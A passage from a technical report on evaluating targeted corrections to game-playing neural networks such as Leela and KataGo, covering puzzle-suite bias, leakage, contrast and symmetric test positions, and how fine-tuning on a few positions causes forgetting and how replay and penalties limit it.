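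Results also need to be broken down by puzzle difficulty, because the overall solve rate can rise through gains on hard puzzles even as the network starts to miss easy ones. The original network may already solve almost every easy puzzle, so a correction has little room to improve those results but can still worsen them, while hard puzzles leave more room for gains. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle rated easy may have been a close decision for the network.

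### Selection bias and quiet positions

Puzzles are an unusual selection of positions. *Puzzle Themes* classifies about 31% of them as checkmates and only 0.7% as attempts to save a losing position. Chess.com's large collection has a similar bias. According to *How We Built A Puzzle Database With Half A Million Puzzles*, each puzzle must have a single good move at every turn except the last and end in an obviously winning position. These rules exclude positions with several reasonable moves, which are common in ordinary games.

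How common sacrifices are in a puzzle suite depends on the definition. Lichess tags about 7% of its puzzles as sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues found sacrifices in 26% of the puzzles Leela's policy solves, but they counted any line in which the solver's material falls below its starting level, even briefly.

Results from Ruoss and colleagues show that networks of similar strength can have very different puzzle scores. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move and compared them with Leela's policy. None of the networks used search.

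| Network | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Leela's policy | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Large transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |

The small transformer solved as many puzzles as Leela's policy despite being 267 Elo weaker. The large one was about as strong as Leela's policy but failed fewer than half as many puzzles.

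A correction that makes a network more aggressive can therefore improve its puzzle score while weakening its play in games. Suppose it raises the share of correct moves by 10 points where a sacrifice works and lowers it by 2 points everywhere else. The network then gains 1.1 points on a puzzle suite where sacrifices work in 26% of positions, but loses 1.8 points in games where they work in 2%. The same concern applies to Leela's 519 gains and 129 losses after Sandmann and colleagues made its policy less sensitive to threats, since that is exactly the kind of change that helps on puzzles.

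A second suite, made of quiet positions, can reveal this kind of harm. The tester samples positions from ordinary games and keeps those that a strong engine rates as roughly balanced and whose best move is neither a capture nor a check. Lichess publishes 394 million positions with Stockfish evaluations, though the depth of analysis varies and users chose which positions to analyse. A smaller set, *Open sourced positional puzzles*, has 2,200 positions, sorted by theme and difficulty, whose best moves are positional.

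Quiet positions need a different score, because several moves can be almost equally good. Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on about 62,000 positions from ordinary games as well as on puzzles. One of their smaller networks solved 83% of 1,000 puzzles but chose Stockfish's top move in only 63% of the ordinary positions. Many of the other choices may have been nearly as good. It is more informative to measure how much each changed move costs. Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues convert them to a winning percentage with

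$$W = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

where $c$ is the evaluation. Falling from +100 to −100 costs 18 percentage points, while falling from +800 to +600 costs 5, so the score gives more weight to errors that put the result in doubt.

A puzzle suite could entirely miss small losses in quiet positions that add up over a game. Suppose the corrected network chooses a different move in 400 of 5,000 quiet positions, and those moves lose 1.5 points on average. Averaged over all 5,000 positions, the loss is 0.12 points per move. If the losses from individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is about 0.03, so a test on these positions detects the loss easily. Over 40 moves in such positions, the loss would add up to nearly five points, or about 33 Elo in an even match, if every loss carried through to the result.

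Only the changed moves need evaluation, so the tester can run a long search for each one. The 50 milliseconds per move that Ruoss and colleagues used would be too short for some tests. At that setting, Stockfish had a tournament rating of 2711, well above Leela's policy but below the 2858 of Leela with a 400-simulation search. Ruoss and colleagues also found that moves evaluated first get slightly less accurate scores, because Stockfish reuses stored results from earlier searches. Clearing those results between moves prevents the evaluation order from biasing the comparison towards one network.

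A quiet suite can also detect changes in how the network ranks moves below its top choice. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the network's ranking of all legal moves with the engine's, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A correction can lower $\tau$ without changing the top move, and the new ranking can still alter a tree search.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when the puzzles used to evaluate a correction also helped to shape it. This can happen through training on them or through using them to choose the size of the correction. Suppose a developer tries 12 sizes, none of which has any real effect, and the measured gains are independent, each with a standard error of 0.1 points. The best of the 12 will show a gain of about 0.16 points on average. Results for neighbouring sizes are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

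Sandmann and colleagues tried 12 strengths for each of their activation edits. They chose the best strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. For the edit that made Leela less sensitive to threats, the average solve rate on the held-out halves was 92.4%. Choosing the strength and measuring the solve rate on all 10,000 puzzles gives 92.5%, so using the same puzzles for both inflates the result only slightly. They also compared several concepts and layers on the held-out halves before choosing which edit to highlight, which could inflate the result too, but a gain of almost four points is too large for that choice to explain. The standard deviation across splits was 0.2 points, but it does not measure the uncertainty for new puzzles, since every split reuses the same 10,000.

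Leakage can also come from closely related positions. If the corrective training includes one puzzle and the test includes another from two moves later in the same game, the test partly measures memorization. Lichess lists the source game for each puzzle, so testers can keep all the puzzles from one game on the same side of the split. In Go, they should also keep rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies of a position together.

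Overlap with the original network's training data is less serious, because the original and corrected networks both had that training. Ruoss and colleagues found that 1.33% of their starting positions were also in their networks' training data. Such overlap could raise the solve rate slightly, but would not by itself make a correction look harmless.

A held-out suite also loses its value with repeated use. If a developer rejects five corrections because of their results on the held-out puzzles and accepts the sixth, the sixth was chosen partly for its results on those puzzles. It then needs a test on puzzles that were not used in the earlier decisions.

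## Testing positions close to the corrected one

A correction is most likely to go wrong in positions that resemble the corrected one, and a general puzzle suite contains few of these. The correction may work only in the exact positions that the developers used, or it may also change the network's move in similar positions where the original move was right. The nearby set, made by slightly changing corrected positions, can reveal both problems.

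### Three kinds of nearby position

Suppose a chess network used to miss a winning bishop sacrifice on h7, beside Black's castled king, and a correction taught it to play the sacrifice. In a *same-answer position*, the sacrifice still wins. For example, the only change might be to an idle pawn on the other side of the board. In a *contrast position*, one small change makes the network's old move right again. Adding a black knight on f6 can do this, because the knight guards h7 and the sacrifice then loses a bishop for too little in return. A *look-alike* has the same visible pattern but lacks the conditions that make the sacrifice work. For example, the bishop still points at h7 and the king still stands beside that square, but White's queen and knight are too far away to join the attack.

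| Kind of position | The corrected network should | Failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer | Play the sacrifice | Memorising: the correction works only in particular positions |
| Contrast | Play the old move | Over-reach: the correction extends beyond the positions where it is right |
| Look-alike | Decline the sacrifice | Reaction to a surface feature, here a bishop aimed at a castled king |

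A test needs all three kinds of position, because a network that always sacrificed on h7 would pass on every same-answer position and one that never did would pass on all the others. Same-answer positions are also where known repairs have fallen short. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's extra training against ring-shaped groups did not protect it from variants of the same shape.

### Symmetries and other consistency checks

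Symmetry is the easiest source of positions with the same answer, because the rules guarantee that the answer carries over. In chess, a tester can always flip the board top to bottom and swap the colours, including the side to move. Mirroring the board left to right is safe only if neither side can still castle, and rotating it is safe only if there are also no pawns.

A symmetric copy of the corrected position is useless as a test if it gives the network the same input as the original. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, explain that Leela's input always shows the board from the viewpoint of the player to move. A colour-swapped copy therefore produces the same input, and a correction that had memorised a single position would still pass.

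Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how often Leela's evaluations are inconsistent. They used 400 visits and compared evaluations on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), so a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score. Besides symmetries, they checked forced moves and recommended moves. Playing the only legal move should leave the evaluation unchanged, and playing the move Leela recommends should barely change it.

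| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections, no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The rate for rotations and reflections is high partly because Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference among seven transformed copies. The low rate for colour swaps is probably due to the symmetry in Leela's input.

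Consistency depends heavily on search. With one visit, 3.2% of the recommended-move pairs differed by more than 0.5, about a hundred times the rate at 400 visits. An unmodified network could therefore show 32 such failures in 1,000 positions at one visit, and a tester who saw as many in the corrected network might wrongly blame the correction. The tester therefore has to run the original and corrected networks on the same pairs and count only new failures against the correction.

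Random sampling can also miss the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that Leela evaluated differently after a 180° rotation, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest differences. At 1,600 visits, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions the algorithm examined had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% in a random sample of the same size. A tester can search for damage near a corrected position in the same way, but the resulting failure rate does not measure how often the damage occurs in games.

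A consistency check alone can't show which of the two evaluations is wrong, and a network passes the check if it makes the same mistake in both positions. These limits matter less near a corrected position, because the tester already knows the right answer there and can test whether the network gives it in the symmetric copies.

### Adding stones that should not matter

In Go, a tester can add stones where they make no difference. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for cases in which one or two such stones make a program blunder. They placed stones only inside territory that one player already controlled. They called a stone meaningless if adding it, without changing whose turn it was, moved the estimated winning chance by no more than 10 percentage points. The estimates came from an *examiner*, a large KataGo network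 searching 800 positions per move.

A case counted as a failure only if the program played a sound move in the original position and a move that lost at least 50 points in the changed one. The examiner also had to confirm that the original move was still good after the change and that the new move would have been bad before it.

Lan and colleagues ran this search on 99 games by programs and professionals, with about 600,000 possible changed positions per game. Without tree search, KataGo's policy blundered at least once in 70% of the games after one added stone and in 92% after at most two. For the three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, the share was 96% or 97% with at most two added stones. These percentages count every game in which the search found at least one failure, so the chance that a randomly added stone causes a blunder is probably far smaller.

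KataGo became more robust only slowly as it was given more simulations. On 19 of the games, attacks that added at most two stones had a success rate of 100% with up to 25 simulations and 68% with 50. Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the failures and quickly agreed in 90% of them that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every blunder made by a policy without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

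Playing strength, as measured by match results, was a poor guide to how reliable the value output was. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games, yet the search found a value error of at least 70 points in 94% of games for KataGo and 84% for Leela Zero.

Some of the failures came from the move history rather than the stones. Go networks often receive the latest moves as input, and Lan and colleagues found that the policy relied too much on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of attacks that added one stone fell from 84% to 58%. Leela's standard input includes eight board states, and Jenner and colleagues found that changing the earlier states sometimes altered its output a lot. An edited position has no real history, so the tester has to give both networks the same artificial history and check that the result does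 not depend on it.

Fluri and Lan both tested unmodified networks, so their numbers are a baseline for uncorrected networks. Later work has mostly extended the checks to other systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and their rotated copies. The best model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of 500 pairs. The paper also describes work by Martin and colleagues, who reproduced earlier findings of inconsistency in Stockfish at a search depth of 10 plies (single moves by either side) and found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. This supports using a deep search as the reference for judging evaluations.

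### Generating contrast positions

The rules of the game guarantee the answer in a symmetric copy of a position, but there is no rule for finding a small change that makes the old move right again. Jenner and colleagues built a generator that finds such changes automatically. They were studying whether Leela's policy looks ahead, and needed pairs of positions that differ in one detail that changes the best move but that a simple network would overlook. The generator works as follows.

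1. Make every position that differs from the starting one by a single change: add a pawn of either colour on an empty square, remove a pawn, or move a piece other than a pawn to any empty square. After the illegal positions are gone, a few hundred candidates usually remain.
2. Run the strong network, Leela, on each candidate. Keep the candidate only if Leela now gives the previously best move a probability below 10%.
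3. Run a weak network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. Drop the candidate if the weak network's log odds for the same move fall by more than 0.2, which is a fall from 50% to about 45%. Such changes tend to be obvious, like a pawn that attacks the square the piece is moving to.
4. Drop the candidate if Leela's value output shows that the side to move is now much better off, with the gap between its chances of winning and losing up by more than 0.1. In these cases the old move often looks worse only because another move, such as capturing a queen, has become extremely good.
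5. From the remaining candidates, choose the one that changes the weak network's policy least.

Testing a correction requires a different judge in step 2, because the original network has the target error and the corrected network is the one under test. The judge can instead be a deep search by an engine that does not make the target error. In the h7 example, a candidate becomes a contrast position if the engine finds that the sacrifice now fails and the original network's move is best. If the sacrifice is still clearly best, the candidate becomes a same-answer position, so one list of candidates supplies both kinds. The weak network keeps the contrast positions difficult by filtering out changes that would make almost any network reject the sacrifice.

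If the original network declines the sacrifice in all of these contrast positions, it scores perfectly on them, even though it may do so for the wrong reason. The corrected network can then only match or fall below that score, so researchers have to report its losses there alongside its gains on same-answer positions. The failure rate on contrast positions is likely to be higher than in ordinary play, because the filters select for subtle changes.

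Hu and colleagues generated close pairs more simply, by playing one random legal move and keeping the pair if the written piece placement stayed at least 90% similar while Stockfish's evaluation changed by at least 80 centipawns. The evaluation can change without changing the best move, so a tester who wants contrast positions would still have to check whether the best move changed. Look-alikes usually differ from the corrected position by more than one piece, so they are easier to find by searching a game database for the visible pattern.

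### Measuring the change and the harm

Four measurements compare the original and corrected networks on a nearby position $x$. Let $p$ and $p'$ be their policies, $v$ and $v'$ their values, and $a$ and $a'$ the moves they choose.

- The *share of changed top moves* is the fraction of positions in which $a' \neq a$.
- The *policy divergence* measures how far apart the two sets of move probabilities are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jenner and colleagues used in step 5, compares each policy with their average $m = (p + p')/2$:

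$$D(p, p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p'_i \ln\frac{p'_i}{m_i}$$

It is 0 for identical policies and 0.69 for policies with no moves in common.

- The *change in value* is $v'(x) - v(x)$.
- The *judged move loss* is $L(x) = W(x, a) - W(x, a')$, where $W(x, a)$ is the mover's winning percentage after move $a$, according to a deep search. A positive result means that the corrected network chose a worse move.

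Only the judged move loss measures harm directly, because even a single engine often picks a different best move when it searches deeper. *Matilda* (2026) reports that one engine, searching 89,692 chess positions at depths 14 and 21, chose the same best move at both depths in only 67.8% of them. A correction that changes a third of the network's top moves may therefore not make its play any worse.

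Policy divergence can reveal changes that the top move hides. The following two positions are invented, and each has three legal moves.

| | Original policy | Corrected policy | Top move changed? | Divergence | Judged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 55%, 40%, 5% | 40%, 55%, 5% | Yes | 0.012 | 1 point, if the judge rates the moves 62% and 61% |
| Position 2 | 90%, 6%, 4% | 50%, 46%, 4% | No | 0.116 | None |

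The divergence is about ten times larger in the second position, although the network still plays the same move. Such a shift can still affect sampled moves and tree search, so a high divergence is a reason to repeat the test with search.

The tester also needs a judge to assess a change in value. Let $W$ be the judge's winning percentage after the best move. With all the numbers on the same scale, the tester can compare $|v' - W|$ with $|v - W|$ to see whether the value moved closer to the judge's.

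*LLM CHESS* (2025) judges moves with Stockfish at a depth of 20 plies and uses drops of 10, 20 and 30 points in winning percentage as the cutoffs for an inaccuracy, a mistake and a blunder. An average can hide a few severe losses among many small changes, so the share of positions with drops above each cutoff is worth reporting too.

The judge may be unreliable in edited positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a useful check that compares Stockfish, at several time and depth limits, with known answers on unusual boards. Lan and colleagues had their judge also evaluate the position reached by playing the move that had been best before the edit, and used that result if it was higher than the judge's estimate of the edited position. This reduces the risk that the judge misses a good move for the same reason as the network.

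### Plotting results against distance

A simple measure of distance is the number of changes made to the corrected position, such as stones added in Go or generator steps in chess. The horizontal axis starts at zero with the corrected position, continues through positions with one, two and four changes, and ends with the general set. Symmetric copies belong at zero because they don't change the problem, although they may alter most of the network's input.

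A single change to a position can reverse the right answer, so same-answer and contrast positions need separate curves. If one curve combined them, a corrected network that always gave the new answer could look like one that was right half the time on each kind. The four measurements and the share of right moves each go on the vertical axis of a separate plot.

| Right moves on same-answer positions | Judged loss on contrast positions | Loss on the general set | Likely explanation |
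|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the original network's rate after one change | None | None | Memorising |
| High at every distance | Near zero | Near zero | The correction carries over and stops where it should |
| High at every distance | High | Near zero | Over-reach |
| High at every distance | High | Clearly above zero | Broad damage |

The curves should average over many corrected positions, because the neighbours of one position tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester makes 20 neighbours for each of 50 corrected positions. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 neighbours give only as much information as about 149 independent positions, since $1000/(1 + 19 \times 0.3) \approx 149$. Adding corrected positions then improves precision much more than adding neighbours.

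### A correction for one exact position

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, describe a correction that applies to only one move in one position. They had language models play chess, review their games and save notes and programs for later rounds, while the models' weights stayed fixed. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote its own chess engine. In round 14, the engine moved its queen to g4 on the third move of a game it went on to lose. Stockfish rated the move as a mistake that worsened the engine's position by 108 centipawns. The model then added an entry to the engine's avoid list, forbidding that move in that exact position.

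Two rounds later, the same position came up in a game the model would not review, and the engine moved a knight to f3 instead of playing the queen move. When Singh and colleagues removed the entry, later versions of the engine played the queen move again, so the entry alone caused the change.

The entry is a rule in a program rather than a change to a network, but it illustrates one extreme of the measurements. It changes the top move only at distance zero, in the corrected position itself. If one irrelevant pawn moves, the entry no longer applies and the engine may repeat the mistake. The judged loss on contrast positions, look-alikes and the general set is exactly zero because the engine plays as before in all of them.

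Such a rule would pass any test that looks only for collateral damage, unless the replacement move were worse. A report of "no damage" therefore means little without results on same-answer positions. The rule also brings little benefit when the position is rare. By the conversion formula Ruoss and colleagues use, a loss of 108 centipawns lowers the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. If the position occurs in one game in 1,000, avoiding the mistake raises the average score by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

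A rule that covers many positions can still fail to take effect. In the same experiments, another model, GPT-5.5, saved notes and code checks against capturing a pawn on e5 too early with a knight that the opponent could recapture. But the engine used its list of prepared opening moves before running the checks, so in round 20 it still made the capture and lost 263 centipawns. Testers should therefore run nearby positions through the complete program as well as the part that the developers changed.

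## How training on a few positions disturbs the rest of the network

A short calculation shows how each small step of training on one position affects the network on any other position. It also shows how the usual remedies work and why they slow the correction.

### The effect of one training step

Training tries to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output in a position is from the desired output. For the policy, the loss can be $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. The *gradient* $g_x$ of the loss on position $x$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on $x$ moves the weights $\theta$ a little way against the gradient:

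$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_x$$

Here $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. On another position $y$, each weight's change alters the loss by the size of the change times the matching entry of $g_y$. Adding up these contributions gives

$$\Delta L_y \approx g_y \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\; g_x \cdot g_y$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the inner product is positive, the step on $x$ also lowers the loss on $y$, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call these cases transfer and interference, respectively. In this report, *interference* means any change in the output on one position caused by an update made for another, whether it helps or harms.

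Setting $y = x$ gives the progress of the correction, $\eta\,|g_x|^2$. The harm to $y$ per unit of progress is therefore $-g_x \cdot g_y / |g_x|^2$, since the learning rate cancels. This ratio is largest when two positions need different moves but the network processes them in much the same way, which is often true of a corrected position and its contrast positions.

Long training usually brings a network close to its lowest average loss on ordinary positions, and there the gradients of those positions average to about zero. A small step on $x$ then lowers the loss on some ordinary positions and raises it on others by roughly the same total. This may be why a correction can produce many newly solved and newly failed puzzles with hardly any net change. The average loss rises only through the next term of the expansion,

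$$\Delta L_{\text{average}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $d$ is the total change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the average damage, so it pays to stop training once the error is gone.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to sacrifice a bishop. It looks at one feature $f$, which measures how exposed the enemy king is, and sacrifices with probability

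$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wf+b)}}$$

The weights start at $w = 1$ and $b = -2$. The sacrifice wins in the target position, where $f = 1$, but the network plays it only 27% of the time. The sacrifice also wins in a second position, where the king is very exposed, but loses in a third, where the king is sheltered.

| Position | $f$ | Right decision | Gradient $(w, b)$ at the start | Inner product with the target's gradient |
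|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | Sacrifice | (−0.731, −0.731) | 1.069 |
| Very exposed king | 2 | Sacrifice | (−1, −0.5) | 1.097 |
| Sheltered king | 0 | No sacrifice | (0, 0.119) | −0.087 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that one step on the target changes the loss by −0.110 for the very exposed king and +0.009 for the sheltered one. The exact changes are −0.104 and +0.009.

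The harm accumulates, even though it looks negligible. After about 60 steps of training on the target alone, the network plays the winning sacrifice there 90% of the time. The probability of the sacrifice has also risen from 50% to 99% in the position with the very exposed king, and from 12% to 40% in the position with the sheltered king, where the sacrifice loses. If training continues until the probability on the target reaches 96%, the sacrifice becomes the network's most likely move in the sheltered-king position too.

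Two weights are enough to get all three positions right. With $w = 4.2$ and $b = -2$, the target is also at 90% and the position with the sheltered king stays at 12%. Training didn't find this solution because, with $f = 1$, raising $b$ helps the target exactly as much as raising $w$. The harm from raising $b$ would have shown up only if training had included a position with a sheltered king.

### Why narrow data makes it worse

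In a batch of ordinary positions, some call for a sacrifice and others don't, so their effects on a shared weight such as $b$ largely cancel. A batch containing only the target error has nothing to oppose the harmful part of the update, so every step pushes the shared weights in the same direction.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how far the effects of a single update can spread in a larger network. They trained agents to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the highest-valued action. In a typical run, one update on 32 stored moves changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. The effect fell sharply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear one.

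The 10% figure probably doesn't apply to a policy like Leela's. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can switch between two nearly equal actions after a tiny change in those estimates. Schaul and colleagues saw less switching with a method that widens the gaps between values. They measured changes in behaviour rather than harm, and found that some of the switching helped the agents explore.

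In self-play, the network's own moves determine which positions it trains on next, so an update that changes its moves also changes its training data. If the network stops reaching some kind of position, the new data won't repair the damage there.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, show this with a network that also has just one weight and one bias. An agent must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its input is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. The agent starts trained only for the way back, then trains on the whole trip. If the apple is far enough away, the agent forgets how to return before it learns to reach the apple.

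Forgetting was worse for small $c$ because, according to the derivation, the inner product for training on the right move in each phase is proportional to $c^2 - 1$. When $c$ is below 1, learning to go out makes the agent worse at returning, and it gets no practice at returning until it reaches the apple.

### Abilities lost before the agent returned to them

Wołczyk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger games. They divided each game into states that the agent visits early in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) and states that it reaches only after making progress. They tested whether the agent kept its old abilities in the later states while it trained on the early ones.

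In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with a sequence of rooms, researchers first trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it. They then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1, and regularly tested it by placing it in Room 7. Its success rate there dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 from Room 1 during training, but it never returned to its original level.

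The other main experiment used NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The original network had learned to imitate a rule-based program called AutoAscend from 115 billion recorded moves, but it rarely got past the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it to raise its score, with and without three methods for retaining abilities:

- *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to weights that mattered to the original network.
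- *Behavioural cloning* penalises departures from the original behaviour on stored states.
- *Kickstarting* penalises departures from the original policy on states the agent currently visits.

| NetHack agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original network | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuned, no retention method | 647 |
| Fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
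| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed almost all of the original network's strength, and elastic weight consolidation still left the agent weaker than before. However, the runs with retention methods also switched off a bonus for random behaviour, which may account for part of the difference between them and plain fine-tuning.

To test later parts of the dungeon, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it reached a given level, saved 200 such games and let each agent continue from there. One of these levels contains Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The plain agent forgot how to solve it. The kickstarted agent also struggled, because it visited no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning and so the penalty never acted on them. The agent trained with behavioural cloning kept practising the puzzle on AutoAscend's games. In full games, however, its average Sokoban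 score was 0.00 because it hardly ever got far enough to use the skill, so testing only on full games would have shown no benefit from preserving it.

Kickstarting did best in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge. The original network had never learned the early rooms there, and the penalty kept the agent playing badly in them. Behavioural cloning and elastic weight consolidation both kept the success rate in Room 7 stable.

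A control experiment with a simulated robot arm supports the explanation. Plain fine-tuning lost the old skills when the robot needed them last, but did as well as the retention methods when the robot needed them first and so practised them from the beginning.

None of these agents used tree search, and they all had to learn large new parts of a game, so their losses do not predict how much damage a narrow correction would cause.

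### Forgetting in board-game self-play

Self-play can make a board-game network forget even when nobody is correcting a specific error. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style network on Tablut, a historical game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king guarded by 8 defenders. During training, the network got worse against its own earlier versions.

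Lees and Matiisen first rotated the training positions at random and doubled the store of recent games from 8 rounds of self-play to 16. They then also had the network play 25% of its training games against earlier versions of itself. Each step clearly raised the final rating, which reached 1235 Elo above the untrained network. They introduced the rotations and the larger store together, so their experiment does not separate those two effects.

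The changes may not have solved the problem completely. Until round 75, the network won about 70 to 80% of its test games on either side. By round 100 it won 86% as attacker but only 52% as defender. This could be forgetting, but Lees and Matiisen also suggest that the rules may favour the attackers or that defending may be harder to learn.

Extra training on mistakes can also succeed without an overall loss of strength. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued to train a strong network for 9×9 Go. Some of its self-play games started from positions it had misjudged, and the rest started from an empty board. Its win rate against a KataGo network of similar size rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. The win rate reached only 70.2% with ordinary self-play and 69.2% with restarts from randomly chosen past positions, so the gain came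 from choosing misjudged positions. The margins of error were between 2.5 and 2.7 points. They tested playing strength but did not check whether the network now failed on positions it had previously handled correctly, so some local damage could still exist.

### What each remedy changes, and what it costs

The two-weight network gives a rough comparison of the remedies. In each row of the table, the network trains until the target reaches 90%. Before training, it has a 12% chance of playing the losing sacrifice against the sheltered king.

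| Training | Steps needed | Final chance of the losing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 60 | 40% |
| Target only, half the learning rate | 120 | 40% |
| Penalty for leaving the original policy with the sheltered king | 105 | 25% |
| Replay of the sheltered-king position | 140 | 15% |
| Strictest penalty on important weights | 120 | 12% |

The ranking applies only to this example, but the reasons for the differences carry over to larger networks.

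**Replay** mixes ordinary training data with the corrective data. If a share $\rho$ of each batch comes from ordinary positions with average gradient $g_r$, the effect on position $y$ becomes

$$\Delta L_y \approx -\eta\left[(1-\rho)\; g_x \cdot g_y + \rho\; g_r \cdot g_y\right]$$

At the start $g_r$ is close to zero, so replay only slows the correction, by the factor $1-\rho$. Once the correction starts to damage ordinary positions, $g_r$ grows and counteracts the damage. In the example, which adds the sheltered king's gradient to every step, the chance of the losing sacrifice peaks at 22%, when the target is at about 78%, and then falls to 15%. A developer who stops as soon as the error seems fixed may therefore keep the network near its most damaged state.

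Replay protects only the kinds of position it includes. In the robot experiments, 100 stored examples were enough to preserve the old skills, although performance initially dropped further than with a larger store. The mix also needs ordinary positions as well as difficult ones. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, favours positions in which search changed the policy a lot, but draws part of each batch uniformly so that the network doesn't see only unusual positions. KataGo's developers began cautiously, with a mix in which nearly all the games were ordinary.

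**A smaller learning rate** ($\eta$) reduces the harm and the progress of each step by the same factor. In the example, halving it doubles the number of steps and does the same total harm to the sheltered-king position. It helps when the number of steps is fixed, because the weights then move less. By the second-order formula, half the movement causes a quarter of the average damage and achieves about half of the correction. Smaller steps also avoid overshooting, which the first-order formula ignores.

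**A penalty for leaving the original policy** adds a term to the gradient. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained policy matches the original and grows as they separate, so the penalty has no effect at first and opposes drift more strongly as it increases. Calculating it requires the original move probabilities, either from the original network or from a record of its outputs.

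The target position should be exempt from this penalty. If the penalty acts on the target with the same weight as the correction, the target in the example never gets past 63%, because the penalty pulls the network back towards the mistake. Positions a few moves earlier may also need a different move once the error is corrected, so they should be exempt too. The penalty can be temporary. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues reduced the kickstarting term slightly at every step, so that it halved about every 35,000 steps.

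**A penalty on important weights** also adds a term to the gradient, but it acts on the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation adds the loss

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the original value of weight $i$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the original policy responds to that weight. This roughly approximates the second-order damage term and steers the update towards weights that ordinary positions depend on less. In the example, the sheltered king has $f = 0$ and depends only on $b$. The strictest version of the penalty freezes $b$ and leaves $w$ to do all the work, which takes twice as many steps but does no harm.

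A real network rarely has a weight that only the target needs. The penalty also treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for changes that are harmful only in combination. It adds little computation and needs no stored positions during the correction, but it restricts learning. Elastic weight consolidation tended to fail in the robot experiments when the network had only two layers, and Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that a network that small had too little freedom left to learn.

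### Training on the network's own output

Recent work on language models suggests that the source of the corrective data also matters. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how much accuracy the models lost on others. They compared *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains on a fixed set of correct answers, with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

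Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing reinforcement learning's penalty for diverging from the original model made little difference in most of the tests. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from training on answers that the current model produces. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was often enough to protect other tasks, but generating them only once, with the original model, was not.

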